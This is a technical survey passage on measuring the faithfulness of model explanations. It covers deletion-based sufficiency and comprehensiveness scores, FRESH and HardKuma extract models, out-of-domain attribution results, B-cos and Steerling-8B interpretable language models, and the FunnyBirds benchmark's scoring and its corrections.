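A good explanation can fail one of these tests when the text contains redundant evidence. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either word may be enough for the classifier. The extract "superb" then has nearly perfect sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because "wonderful" remains after "superb" is deleted. Sufficiency can also be negative. If "superbly acted" alone raised the probability to 0.99, the score would be −0.04, which counts as better than zero even though the classifier is more certain with the extract than with the full review.

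A select-then-predict model passes the sufficiency test automatically, because it already predicts from the extract. Comprehensiveness has no obvious meaning for it, since the extractor would select another passage if the first were deleted. The two scores are therefore unsuitable for comparing these models directly with word attribution. Researchers usually judge select-then-predict models by their accuracy and use the two scores only for attribution.

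### FRESH: from attribution scores to a guaranteed extract

Earlier select-then-predict models trained the extractor and the classifier together, which is difficult because keeping or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRESH, which separates the two steps. FRESH first trains an ordinary BERT classifier on the full texts. An attribution method, such as attention weights or gradients, then scores how important each word is to this classifier's prediction. FRESH keeps the top 10 to 30 percent of the words, either scattered or as one continuous passage. A second BERT classifier learns to predict the label from these extracts alone.

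FRESH uses a post-hoc method as a component of a by-design model. The attribution scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier. If they are poor, the extracts will contain less useful evidence and the second classifier will make more mistakes, but it will still use only the words in the extract.

The table gives the macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the labels) for the best variant of each method. The joint method is Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's 2016 model, which learns to select words by trial and error.

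| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Topic of news articles (AGNews) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews (Movies) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

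FRESH came within one point of the full-text classifier on the film reviews and the reading task, but lost nine points on the single sentences. Those sentences average 17 words, so a fifth of a sentence is only three or four words. The comparison with joint training mostly shows that FRESH is more reliable. On the single sentences, the joint method ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 over five runs, while the FRESH variants with attention weights stayed between 0.80 and 0.82, so the best joint run beat all of those FRESH runs. Comparing best variants also favors FRESH slightly, because it had four variants and the joint method had two.

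The guarantee covers which words the second classifier used, but not how it used them. If the extract is "plot surprisingly good", a reader can't tell whether "surprisingly" counted for the film, against it, or not at all. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that FRESH can't readily explain why it selected that extract. Because the extractor has read the whole text, its choice of words can also hint at the label, as the selected pixels did in the image experiments.

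They also asked crowd workers to classify 100 texts from each of two tasks using only the extracts. With continuous FRESH passages, people were right on 92 percent of the film reviews and 69 percent of the reading questions. With random passages of the same length, they were right on 84 and 65 percent. The four-point difference on the reading questions could easily be chance with only 100 texts. The 84 percent shows that almost any long enough passage of a film review reveals the opinion, so high accuracy from an extract is weak evidence that the extractor chose well.

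### Attribution scores outside the training domain

The same comparison with random selection was essential in the largest study of both approaches. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested explanations on texts from a different source than the training data. They did not invent either of the select-then-predict models they used, so their results are a partly independent check on FRESH.

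The experiments used six datasets. Three have two labels, positive and negative: single sentences from the FRESH study, longer film reviews from IMDB, and Yelp reviews. The other three are Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, which also have a neutral label. Each model was trained on one dataset, then tested without retraining on that dataset's test set and the test sets of the two others in its group. This gave six in-domain tests and twelve out-of-domain tests.

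The researchers applied five post-hoc attribution methods to a BERT classifier: Integrated Gradients, attention weights, attention weights multiplied by their gradients ("scaled attention"), the input multiplied by its gradient, and DeepLift, which DeepSHAP builds on. They also included a sixth set of random scores. They kept or deleted the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words and averaged the results.

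They also normalised the scores by the probability $s_0$ that the classifier gives to the same label for a blank input. As long as neither the extract nor the deletion raises the probability above its value for the full text, their definitions reduce to

$$\mathrm{NormSuff}=\frac{s(x_R)-s_0}{s(x)-s_0},\qquad \mathrm{NormComp}=\frac{s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})}{s(x)-s_0}.$$

Higher is now better for both scores. The first is the share of the rise from the blank input to the full text that the extract produces on its own, and the second is the share lost when the extract is deleted. In the review example, with a blank input at 0.30, the scores are 0.92 and 0.85.

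Chrysostomou and Aletras found that faithfulness scores rose in many cases outside the training domain, although the researchers had expected a fall like that in accuracy. The table averages their published results over the six in-domain and twelve out-of-domain tests.

| Method | Sufficiency, in domain | Sufficiency, out of domain | Comprehensiveness, in domain | Comprehensiveness, out of domain |
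|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Scaled attention | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Input × gradient | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| DeepLift | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

On average, only comprehensiveness rose, and scores for randomly chosen words rose too. These random scores were higher out of domain in ten of the twelve tests, although a random choice of words can't have become more faithful. Integrated Gradients gained 0.03 and random selection 0.04, so the method's lead over chance shrank. Without the random baseline, a reader would conclude that Integrated Gradients explains a model better on unfamiliar texts.

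The normalisation may be partly responsible. If the classifier gives 0.95 to the full text and 0.50 to a blank one, a deletion that lowers the output by 0.05 scores 0.11. If the classifier gives the full text only 0.70 because it is unfamiliar, the same drop scores 0.25. The published averages can't show how much of the rise comes from this effect.

The researchers recommend trusting an attribution method out of domain only if it beats random scores. Scaled attention beat random scores and every other method on both measures in all 18 tests. DeepLift fell below random on both measures for the music and pantry reviews even in domain, so the random baseline is just as necessary for in-domain test sets.

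### Select-then-predict models on the same texts

The two select-then-predict models were FRESH and HardKuma. HardKuma trains its extractor and classifier together, using a smooth approximation of the choice between keeping and dropping a word. It uses an LSTM, an older type of network than BERT, so Chrysostomou and Aletras compared it with an LSTM trained on full texts. Both select-then-predict models lost accuracy out of domain, as they expected. They also compared the two models with full-text models facing the same change.

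HardKuma's performance was not significantly different from that of its full-text counterpart in nine of the twelve out-of-domain tests. Its F1 was on average 2.2 points lower out of domain and 2.6 points lower in domain, so selecting evidence did not reduce F1 more on unfamiliar texts. But two models can also perform similarly because both fail. When trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, the full-text LSTM scored 41.0 and HardKuma 47.2, both below the score of about 50 expected from guessing between two equally common labels. BERT scored 91.0 on the same test.

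FRESH's scores depended heavily on the attribution method. With plain attention weights, it scored 81.1 on the single sentences, almost exactly the 0.81 that Jain and colleagues had reported. Scaled attention raised this to 87.7, against 90.1 for the full text, so most of the original nine-point loss came from poor word selection. With scaled attention or DeepLift, FRESH did not differ significantly from full-text BERT in five of the twelve out-of-domain tests.

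FRESH's average loss with scaled attention grew from 2.9 points in domain to 5.4 out of domain. Much of the increase came from one test, in which FRESH was trained on Yelp and tested on single sentences about films. It scored 59.3, compared with 86.8 for full-text BERT. The researchers say that FRESH with scaled attention or DeepLift beat HardKuma in every case, but their tables contain two exceptions. HardKuma scored 72.4 on the same Yelp-to-film test and was slightly ahead on the music reviews in domain.

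HardKuma's extracts also show that the length of an explanation can depend on the training data. The model kept 57 percent of each test sentence when trained on the single sentences, but only 14 percent of the same sentences when trained on Yelp. A shorter extract is therefore not a sign of simpler evidence.

The choice of words also changes with the training domain. In the instrument review "Work great and sound good", the models trained on instrument and music reviews gave more weight to "sound good", while the one trained on pantry goods focused on "Work great". This makes sense because grocery reviews rarely mention sound, and a faithful explanation should reveal such differences.

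The rankings from Integrated Gradients and from input × gradient stayed strongly correlated between models trained on different domains. The correlations were lower for scaled attention and DeepLift, which Chrysostomou and Aletras take as a sign that these methods are less tied to accidental patterns in the training data. Alternatively, a ranking that hardly changes between models may reflect the text more than the model, the same concern that motivated the randomisation tests for images. However, the models all started from the same pretrained BERT, so they may have used many of the same words.

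### Good scores and good extracts

Chrysostomou and Aletras concluded that deletion scores can't predict how well FRESH will do. For each pair of datasets, they ranked the attribution methods by deletion score and by the accuracy of the resulting FRESH classifiers. The two rankings should agree if deletion scores measure the quality of an extract, but only four of the 36 rank correlations were significant.

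The test was too small to rule out a connection. With only five methods to rank, a correlation has to reach about 0.9 to be significant, and 33 of the 36 correlations were positive. Several Integrated Gradients results for Amazon reviews also match another method's exactly, which suggests copying errors that may have affected the rankings. The practical conclusion still holds, because the correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.97 and nobody could know in advance whether a given case would have a high or low one.

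On the pantry reviews, DeepLift scored worse than random words on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, yet the FRESH classifier trained on its extracts reached 67.2, almost the same as with scaled attention (67.3) and three points below the score with the full text. The extracts evidently contained the evidence needed for the label, but the original classifier couldn't use it when given the extracts alone.

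One explanation is that the original classifier was trained only on complete reviews, so its output for a few isolated words may reveal little about how it uses those words in context. Suppose two classifiers rely equally on "superbly acted" when given a full review, and both score the review 0.95. The first was also trained on fragments and scores the two words alone 0.90, while the second scores them 0.60. The same extract then has a sufficiency of 0.05 for the first classifier and 0.35 for the second, only because the first is more robust to fragments.

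Comprehensiveness has the same weakness, because a review with words deleted is also unlike the texts the classifier was trained on. A random baseline only partly corrects for this. Random deletion mostly removes words such as "the" and "of", whereas an attribution method may remove all the adjectives, and one kind of deletion can leave the text less like the training data than the other. Retraining on reviews with deleted words would remove the mismatch, but it would test a new model and introduce the problems of remove-and-retrain. FRESH avoids the difficulty because its second classifier trains on extracts from the start.

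### Why the criteria disagree even without strange inputs

The criteria would still disagree even if every input were familiar. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small model of four features, which can stand for four words. The model's score ranges from 0 to 1 and is 1.00 with all four words. Deleting only the first word lowers the score by 0.60, and deleting only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05 respectively. Three explanations assign different importance to the words, and each criterion based on extracts uses the two words that an explanation rates most important.

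| Explanation | Importance of words 1 to 4 | Top two words | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| S | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each measure the model correctly, but a different explanation does best on each. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting the effect of a deletion from the importance values, here deleting one word at a time. Explanation I predicts these effects perfectly, so it does best on infidelity. But the first word has its large effect only in combination with others. Words 1 and 2 alone give a score of 0.05, so explanation I does worst on sufficiency. Explanation S does best on sufficiency,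 and explanation C does best on comprehensiveness because the model scores only 0.05 without words 3 and 4.

Shanklin and colleagues describe a criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They express eight published criteria in this form. Some test whether importance values predict changes in the score, others whether the selected features are needed, and the rest whether those features are enough. They treat these as different claims about an extract, and calling it "faithful" doesn't specify which one is meant. Guo and colleagues used the common notation of *DeepFaith* to train an explainer, whereas Shanklin and colleagues ask what would justify choosing one criterion over another.

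Their answer depends on what the explanation is for, which they illustrate with a lending example. A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice listing the two largest values would name the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

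This argument explains why the criteria can disagree, but the four-word model was built to produce disagreement and doesn't show how often it happens with real classifiers. In practice, strange inputs and differences in what the criteria measure probably both contribute. Experimenters can reduce the effect of strange inputs by training on incomplete texts. To address the differences in what the criteria measure, they need to decide what the reader will use the extract for. Experimenters who report a single faithfulness score make this decision implicitly.

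### B-cos language models

More recent work changes the language model itself so that its explanations are easier to trust. In 2022, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced B-cos networks for images, which replace the ordinary weighted sum in each unit with

$$f(x)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,w^\top x,$$

where $w$ is a weight vector of length 1. With $B=1$ this is the usual sum. With a larger $B$, the unit responds strongly only to inputs that point in the same direction as its weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. For any one input, the whole network acts as a single linear map, and the contributions of the input's parts add up exactly to the output.

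*B-cos LM* (2025), by Wang, Rao and colleagues, applies this to language. The researchers convert pretrained models such as BERT and fine-tune them for classification. They report accuracy comparable to ordinary fine-tuning, and explanations more faithful than those of post-hoc methods on tests that include sufficiency and comprehensiveness. People also found the explanations easier to interpret. The same team built the models and ran these tests, and deletion scores on text have the problems described above.

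Contributions that sum exactly to the output also don't necessarily predict how the output changes when the input changes. For example, a unit with $B=2$, weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and input $(3,4)$ has a cosine of 1 and an output of 5, made up of contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second input to zero lowers the output to 1.08, a drop of 3.92 instead of 3.2, because the deletion also changes the cosine.

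### Agreement and validity in Steerling-8B

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make that prediction part of their definition of faithfulness. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, and the team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 randomisation tests. Their first condition is agreement. If an attribution predicts that an intervention will change the score of an output word by $\hat\Delta$, and the actual change is $\Delta$, then

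$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi$$

for some stated tolerance $\xi$. The second condition is validity, which requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or internal states used in the test.

The familiar complaints about post-hoc methods are failures of one of the two conditions, agreement or validity. A gradient fails agreement when the effect of a very small change differs from the effect of removing a word. Deletion methods such as SHAP fail validity when they replace words with zeros or random words that the model never learned to treat as missing. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to find a concept in a network's activations, can fail agreement because a model may store information without using it. Madsen and colleagues base this argument on earlier studies rather than a new experiment on attribution methods. They argue that such methods can succeed, but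 that ordinary training does not guarantee it.

Their own model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked words, one block at a time. Because it trained on texts with masked words, a mask is a familiar way of saying that a word is missing. Before each prediction, a concept module splits the model's internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon .$$

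The part $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 named concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of directions for a larger set of unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so the score of each possible output word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

The sum is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, and any vector can be split this way. The split's value as an explanation depends on how much passes through named concepts. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large remainder would make the split meaningless, and they train the model to keep the remainder small. By their measure, 88 percent of the contributions in Steerling-8B come from the concept module, but that figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes with a description. Steerling-8B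 is therefore only partly a by-design model in the sense used for Information Pursuit or FRESH, whose explanations list all the evidence that reaches the final classifier.

The model uses Integrated Gradients for attribution to input words, with a mask in place of each word as the baseline. This is a clear improvement on a baseline of zeros. Training covered only the two ends of the method's line from the mask to the actual word, so the model never received an input halfway between a mask and "superb". Madsen and colleagues, however, describe all the points on the line as states the model trained on.

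Integrated Gradients can understate the effect of removing one word when a prediction depends on two words together, as with the product function at the start of this reference. Steerling-8B would be a good model for measuring this error, because one could mask single words without creating strange inputs and compare the actual changes with those Integrated Gradients predicts. The four interpretability measures that Guide Labs tracked during training all concern the concept module and don't include this comparison.

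### What the concept module costs

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show how much interpretability itself reduces performance. Training with less computing power should also reduce it, and differences in data and in the method of generating text could raise or lower it.

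The team also trained smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data, which allows a cleaner comparison. The researchers describe the performance penalty as a small, fixed offset, but the offset is in the exponents of their scaling curves, so the performance gap changes with model size. Doubling the computing power lowered the loss of ordinary next-word models by about 4.1 percent without the module and 4.7 percent with it. For models that fill in masks, the figures were 3.6 and 4.9 percent. The interpretable models improved faster, probably because the list of concepts is a heavy load for a tiny model. The module makes up 89 percent of the smallest model's parameters and 4 percent at 8 billion parameters.

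Such a fast improvement can't continue indefinitely. The simple curve, extended to the size of Steerling-8B, predicts a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A more flexible curve came closer, predicting 2.61. To measure how much the module raises the loss at full size, someone would have to train the same 8-billion-parameter model without it.

The first training run also showed that a concept can have a name and an exact contribution and still be hard to use. Late in that run, the team tried to steer the text towards chosen concepts by adding their directions to the model's internal state, but this didn't work reliably. They attribute the failure to the absence of such edits in training, which violates their own validity condition.

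## FunnyBirds, a synthetic image test for both kinds of explanation

Covering part of a photograph, like deleting words from a review, gives most classifiers an unfamiliar kind of input. Photographs also have no known correct explanation to compare against, and explanations come in different forms, such as heat maps or sets of similar training images, that have no common scale. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) addressed all three problems in *FunnyBirds* by using rendered birds whose parts they could remove. They scored 24 combinations of model and explanation method, including by-design models and post-hoc methods.

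### Birds with removable parts

Each bird has a neutral body and five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The researchers modelled 4 beaks, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet, 3 pairs of eyes and 9 tails, which allow 2,592 combinations. They chose 50 of these at random as species, then rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert named the species correctly in 97.4 percent of the test images.

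To measure how much a network relies on a bird's beak, the researchers render the same scene without the beak, run the network again and record how far the score for the species falls. They also remove between zero and five random parts from half of the training images, so that the altered test images resemble images the network was trained on. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so the training labels mark as correct every species that has all the remaining parts. A network trained this way may use more parts than one trained only on complete birds.

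The measured drop is a simplified ground truth because it treats each part as if it acted alone. Removing the beak may hardly lower the score if the other parts are enough to identify the species, as with redundant words in a review. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because most explanations also give one number per feature.

### One bird through the protocols

The table uses a simplified bird with three parts and a species score of 25 as an example. It shows how far the score falls when each part is removed, and how an explanation divides its total attribution among the parts.

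| Part | Drop in score when removed | Share of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6 | 40% |
| Wings | 3 | 50% |
| Tail | 1 | 10% |

Correctness compares the order of the two columns. The explanation swaps the beak and the wings, so the ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, and Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\,(1^2+1^2+0^2)}{3\,(3^2-1)}=0.5 .$$

The benchmark rescales this to $(1+\rho)/2=0.75$. A random order scores 0.5 on average and a reversed order scores 0. Only the order counts, so shares of 34, 65 and 1 percent would also score 0.75. With all five parts, swapping the top two would lower the score only to 0.95.

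Completeness depends on which parts the explanation marks as important, meaning those whose share of the attribution exceeds a threshold $t$. Suppose no other species combines this beak with these wings. With $t$ at 20 percent, the explanation selects both. It passes the first check because the two parts are enough to identify the species. It passes the second if the network still predicts the species when the tail is removed, and the third if the network predicts another species when only the tail remains.

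A fourth check, distractibility, penalises an explanation for selecting parts or background objects whose removal lowers the score by less than 5 percent. Here that limit is 1.25, and removing the tail lowers the score by less, so the explanation correctly leaves it out. Completeness is the mean of the distractibility result and the average of the first three checks. This explanation can therefore score a full 1.0 even though it ranks the parts in the wrong order. With $t$ at 5 percent, it would also select the tail, and if the bird had no background objects, distractibility would then fall to 0 and completeness to 0.5. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which reuses the protocol, the software tries thresholds from 1 to 50 percent and keeps the one with the best trade-off.

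Contrastivity needs the full set of five parts. Suppose species A shares only the beak and wings with the bird in the image, and species B shares only the feet and tail. The experimenter computes one explanation for A and another for B. The beak and wings should receive more importance in the explanation for A than in the one for B, and the feet and tail should receive less. Each correct comparison earns half a point. Explanations that differed at random would score about 0.5, and identical ones would score 0. The overall benchmark score is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

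### Converting explanations into part importances

For a heat map, a part's importance is the sum of the pixel scores within its outline, which the researchers widen slightly to include the edges. This favours large parts, so a map with the same score at every pixel would rank the parts by area and do well on any network that relies mostly on the large ones. The 24 combinations don't include such a map or one with random scores, so the benchmark lacks the control that proved essential for text. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) suggest in *SIC* that not adjusting for part size may have lowered the correctness score of their own by-design model.

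The conversion puts two post-hoc methods at a larger disadvantage. LIME, which estimates importance from many altered copies of an image, only marks each pixel as important or unimportant here, so it provides no part importances and gets zeros for correctness and contrastivity in the published table. Rollout, which combines the attention weights of a transformer network, can't produce a separate map for each species and gets a zero for contrastivity. The overall mean counts these zeros as real failures, although they represent missing measurements.

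ProtoPNet, an explainable-by-design model, compares regions of an image with stored regions of training images, called prototypes. Hesse and colleagues drew a box around each matching region, filled it with one value and added up the boxes. A box around a bird's tail can also cover its feet, so the feet receive importance too, perhaps wrongly. Hesse and colleagues warn that comparisons between different kinds of explanation are not entirely fair.

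### Scores for the 24 combinations

The post-hoc methods explained three standard networks: the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet-50, and the transformer ViT-B/16. RISE, one of these methods, covers random areas of the image thousands of times and records how the network's class score changes. Chefer LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. The table gives the overall score, with correctness in brackets.

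| Post-hoc method | VGG16 (accuracy 99%) | ResNet-50 (accuracy 100%) | ViT-B/16 (accuracy 98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 0.85 (0.67) | 0.81 (0.59) | 0.82 (0.65) |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.83 (0.69) | 0.75 (0.53) | 0.76 (0.63) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.66 (0.70) |
| RISE | 0.78 (0.73) | 0.62 (0.56) | 0.77 (0.79) |
| Input × gradient | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.64 (0.54) | 0.57 (0.51) |
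| Chefer LRP | – | – | 0.86 (0.74) |
| Rollout | – | – | 0.52 (0.76) |
| LIME | 0.30 (none) | 0.29 (none) | 0.30 (none) |

The choice of network matters as much as the choice of explanation method. Grad-CAM's overall score is 0.20 higher on VGG16 than on ViT-B/16, though both networks classify almost every bird correctly.

Hesse and colleagues count four models as explainable by design: ProtoPNet, BagNet, B-cos networks and $\mathcal{X}$-DNN. BagNet classifies patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and adds up their evidence. B-cos networks are the image models on which the B-cos language models are based. $\mathcal{X}$-DNN is a ResNet-50 without bias terms, which allows Integrated Gradients to be calculated quickly and exactly. It is therefore hardly different from a standard network with a post-hoc method.

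ProtoPNet's published correctness was 0.24, which corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52. A vague explanation should score about 0.5, so a score this low suggests that the order was reversed or the calculation was wrong. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the benchmark's published code. Fixing it raised correctness to 0.75 and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56. The table gives both sets of scores.

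| By-design model | Accuracy | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 100% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos network | 96% | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| $\mathcal{X}$-DNN | 99% | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ProtoPNet, as published | 94% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ProtoPNet, corrected | 94% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Opłatek and colleagues had objected to the boxes. In their conference paper, they credited more precise similarity maps with raising ProtoPNet's correctness from 0.24 to 0.73. With the code fixed, the boxes score 0.75 and the similarity maps 0.83, so the gain from the maps is 0.08. They maintain that their conclusion still holds, and the maps do still score higher than the boxes. The 0.83 would be the highest correctness in either table, although Hesse and colleagues had described ProtoPNet as poor on this measure.

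### By-design models win individually

The published scores average 0.75 for the four by-design models and 0.67 for the 20 post-hoc combinations. Leaving out LIME and Rollout, which lack some of the scores, raises the post-hoc average to 0.75 too. With ProtoPNet corrected, the by-design average rises to 0.80. Much of that lead comes from BagNet, without which the by-design average is 0.77.

A comparison on the same type of network is more informative. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scores 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the B-cos version of the network, 0.79 for $\mathcal{X}$-DNN and 0.69 for the corrected ProtoPNet. When Hesse and colleagues trained the standard networks a second time, the overall scores changed by up to 0.039, so the B-cos network's lead of 0.01 means little. The B-cos network was also less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 and more influenced by background objects.

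BagNet is the only by-design model that scores higher overall than every combination of post-hoc method and model, and it leads the best of them by 0.04. On correctness, RISE on ViT-B/16 scores higher than BagNet, at 0.79. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that by-design models as a group give better explanations.

BagNet's win also depends on the test, which measures one part at a time and so suits a model that adds up local evidence. Hesse and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its score. Users still benefit from this design, because a heat map describes such a model more accurately than it describes a network in which distant parts interact.

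BagNet's map shows how the patches add up to the score, yet its correctness of 0.76 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.52. The conversion probably causes some of this shortfall. A patch 33 pixels wide can cover an eye and much of the beak, so the benchmark may assign its evidence to the wrong part. A by-design model can therefore score lower because of how the benchmark processes its explanation.

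### How firm the measured importances are

Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, repeated the RISE experiment with the original networks and part removals, and matched the published correctness scores to within 0.005. The paper also reports the rank correlations before rescaling, which were 0.115 on ResNet-50, 0.452 on VGG16 and 0.576 on ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 correlation appears in the benchmark as 0.56 after rescaling, which could easily be mistaken for moderate success even though the ranking is close to random.

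He then tested the explanations against two other removal methods, which fill the gap from the surrounding pixels or replace the part with background texture. As a reference, he ranked the parts by how much the score changed under the original removal. This ranking had an average correlation of 0.913 with the original importances, but only 0.324 with those from the new removals. The importance that the benchmark treats as true therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter removes the part.

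The three versions aren't necessarily equally credible. The networks had trained on birds with cleanly missing parts, but not on these repaired or textured images, so some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliar inputs. Three common methods also kept the same order under the original and new removals. On average over the three networks, RISE did best, followed by Integrated Gradients and then input × gradient.

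### From rendered birds to photographs

Hesse and colleagues also tried real background images and textured parts, and their results hardly changed. They still recommend testing on photographs too, because rendered birds lack many of the difficulties of real images.

A year later, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) applied the correctness test to ImageNet photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. Since they could not remove a real bird's beak cleanly, they divided each photograph into 16 patches and blanked out one at a time. Before the test, they fine-tuned every network on a mixture of complete photographs and photographs with one random patch missing. They compared how much the score dropped when each patch was blanked out with the attribution in that patch. The table shows the rank correlations, with the FunnyBirds scores converted back to the same scale.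 All the post-hoc methods were applied to a ResNet-50.

| Model or method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| B-cos network | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Input × gradient | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The main result also holds on ImageNet, with BagNet far ahead and the B-cos network second. The finer ranking is less consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two datasets for the 19 post-hoc methods that the 2024 study scored on both. Integrated Gradients worked better with a black baseline on the rendered birds and with a random one on photographs. The ImageNet test measures only correctness, so it doesn't show whether the completeness and contrastivity results also hold there.

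BagNet was as accurate as the standard ResNet-50 on FunnyBirds, but less accurate on photographs. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it reached 68.4 percent on complete photographs, compared with 76.9 percent for ResNet-50 and 82.7 percent for ViT-B/16. Many real objects are harder to recognise in small patches than the five bird parts, which come from a small catalogue. The B-cos network lost much less accuracy, reaching 75.8 percent, and its attribution quality was correspondingly closer to that of the post-hoc methods.

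Even on ImageNet, the B-cos network's lead depends on which standard network it is compared with. In You's full-scale run of the same test, Integrated Gradients with a random baseline reached a correlation of 0.49 on VGG16, compared with 0.31 for the B-cos network. VGG16 was less accurate, at 72.1 percent. Choosing a standard network that is easier to explain can thus improve explanations more than switching to some by-design models, though it may reduce accuracy.

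### Later uses of the benchmark

Wolf and colleagues used FunnyBirds in 2025 to test SIC, a by-design model that compares an image with a few stored training examples and uses a B-cos network to show which pixels match. SIC scored 0.72 for correctness, 0.95 for contrastivity and 0.97 for completeness. BagNet scored about four points higher on both correctness and contrastivity. The researchers report that SIC beat ProtoPNet and the B-cos network on eight of nine measures, but they used ProtoPNet's uncorrected scores. ProtoPNet's corrected score for correctness is 0.75, slightly higher than SIC's.

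Part importances also don't show whether a prototype makes sense to a person, because a model that matches beaks with tails could still rank the parts correctly. In a separate check, Hesse and colleagues found that only 510 of 1,000 image patches shared a bird part with the prototype they supposedly resembled, and about a quarter touched no part. *Tell me why* (2025) addressed this gap in the evaluation by adding tests of whether a prototype consistently matches the same part and whether the match survives noise.

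Much of the later work covers only one family of methods. *ProtoQuant* (2026) compares its results with other prototype models, while the 2026 work on Integrated Gradients compares related attribution methods on the three standard networks. *ConEx* (2026) applies the protocol to a new kind of saliency map. *FunnyNodules* (2025) applies the idea of a customisable synthetic dataset to medical images and includes both standard and prototype models, but its experiments are meant to demonstrate the dataset, not to rank the models.

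*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) treats the FunnyBirds score as a measure of an attribution map's true quality and checks other metrics against it. The score may be too biased for this role, because it favours large parts and assumes that parts act independently. A metric with the same biases would agree with the score and look more reliable than it is.

### A test for question-based classifiers

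No question-based classifier appears to have a published FunnyBirds score. The 24 combinations include neither a question-based model nor a concept bottleneck model. The 2022 Information Pursuit study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues predates the benchmark, and their 2023 work on V-IP used the CUB bird photographs.

The dataset would suit a classifier based on a sequence of questions. The queries could be five questions, such as "which of the nine tails does the bird have?". If the variants are about equally common, the tail question provides up to 3.2 bits of information and the wing question up to 2.6, while identifying one of 50 species requires 5.6. Two or three questions would therefore identify most birds. A part's importance for a species could be the change in that species' log-probability after the question about the part is answered, with zero for parts that were not queried. This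 would give separate importances for each species, as the contrastivity test requires.

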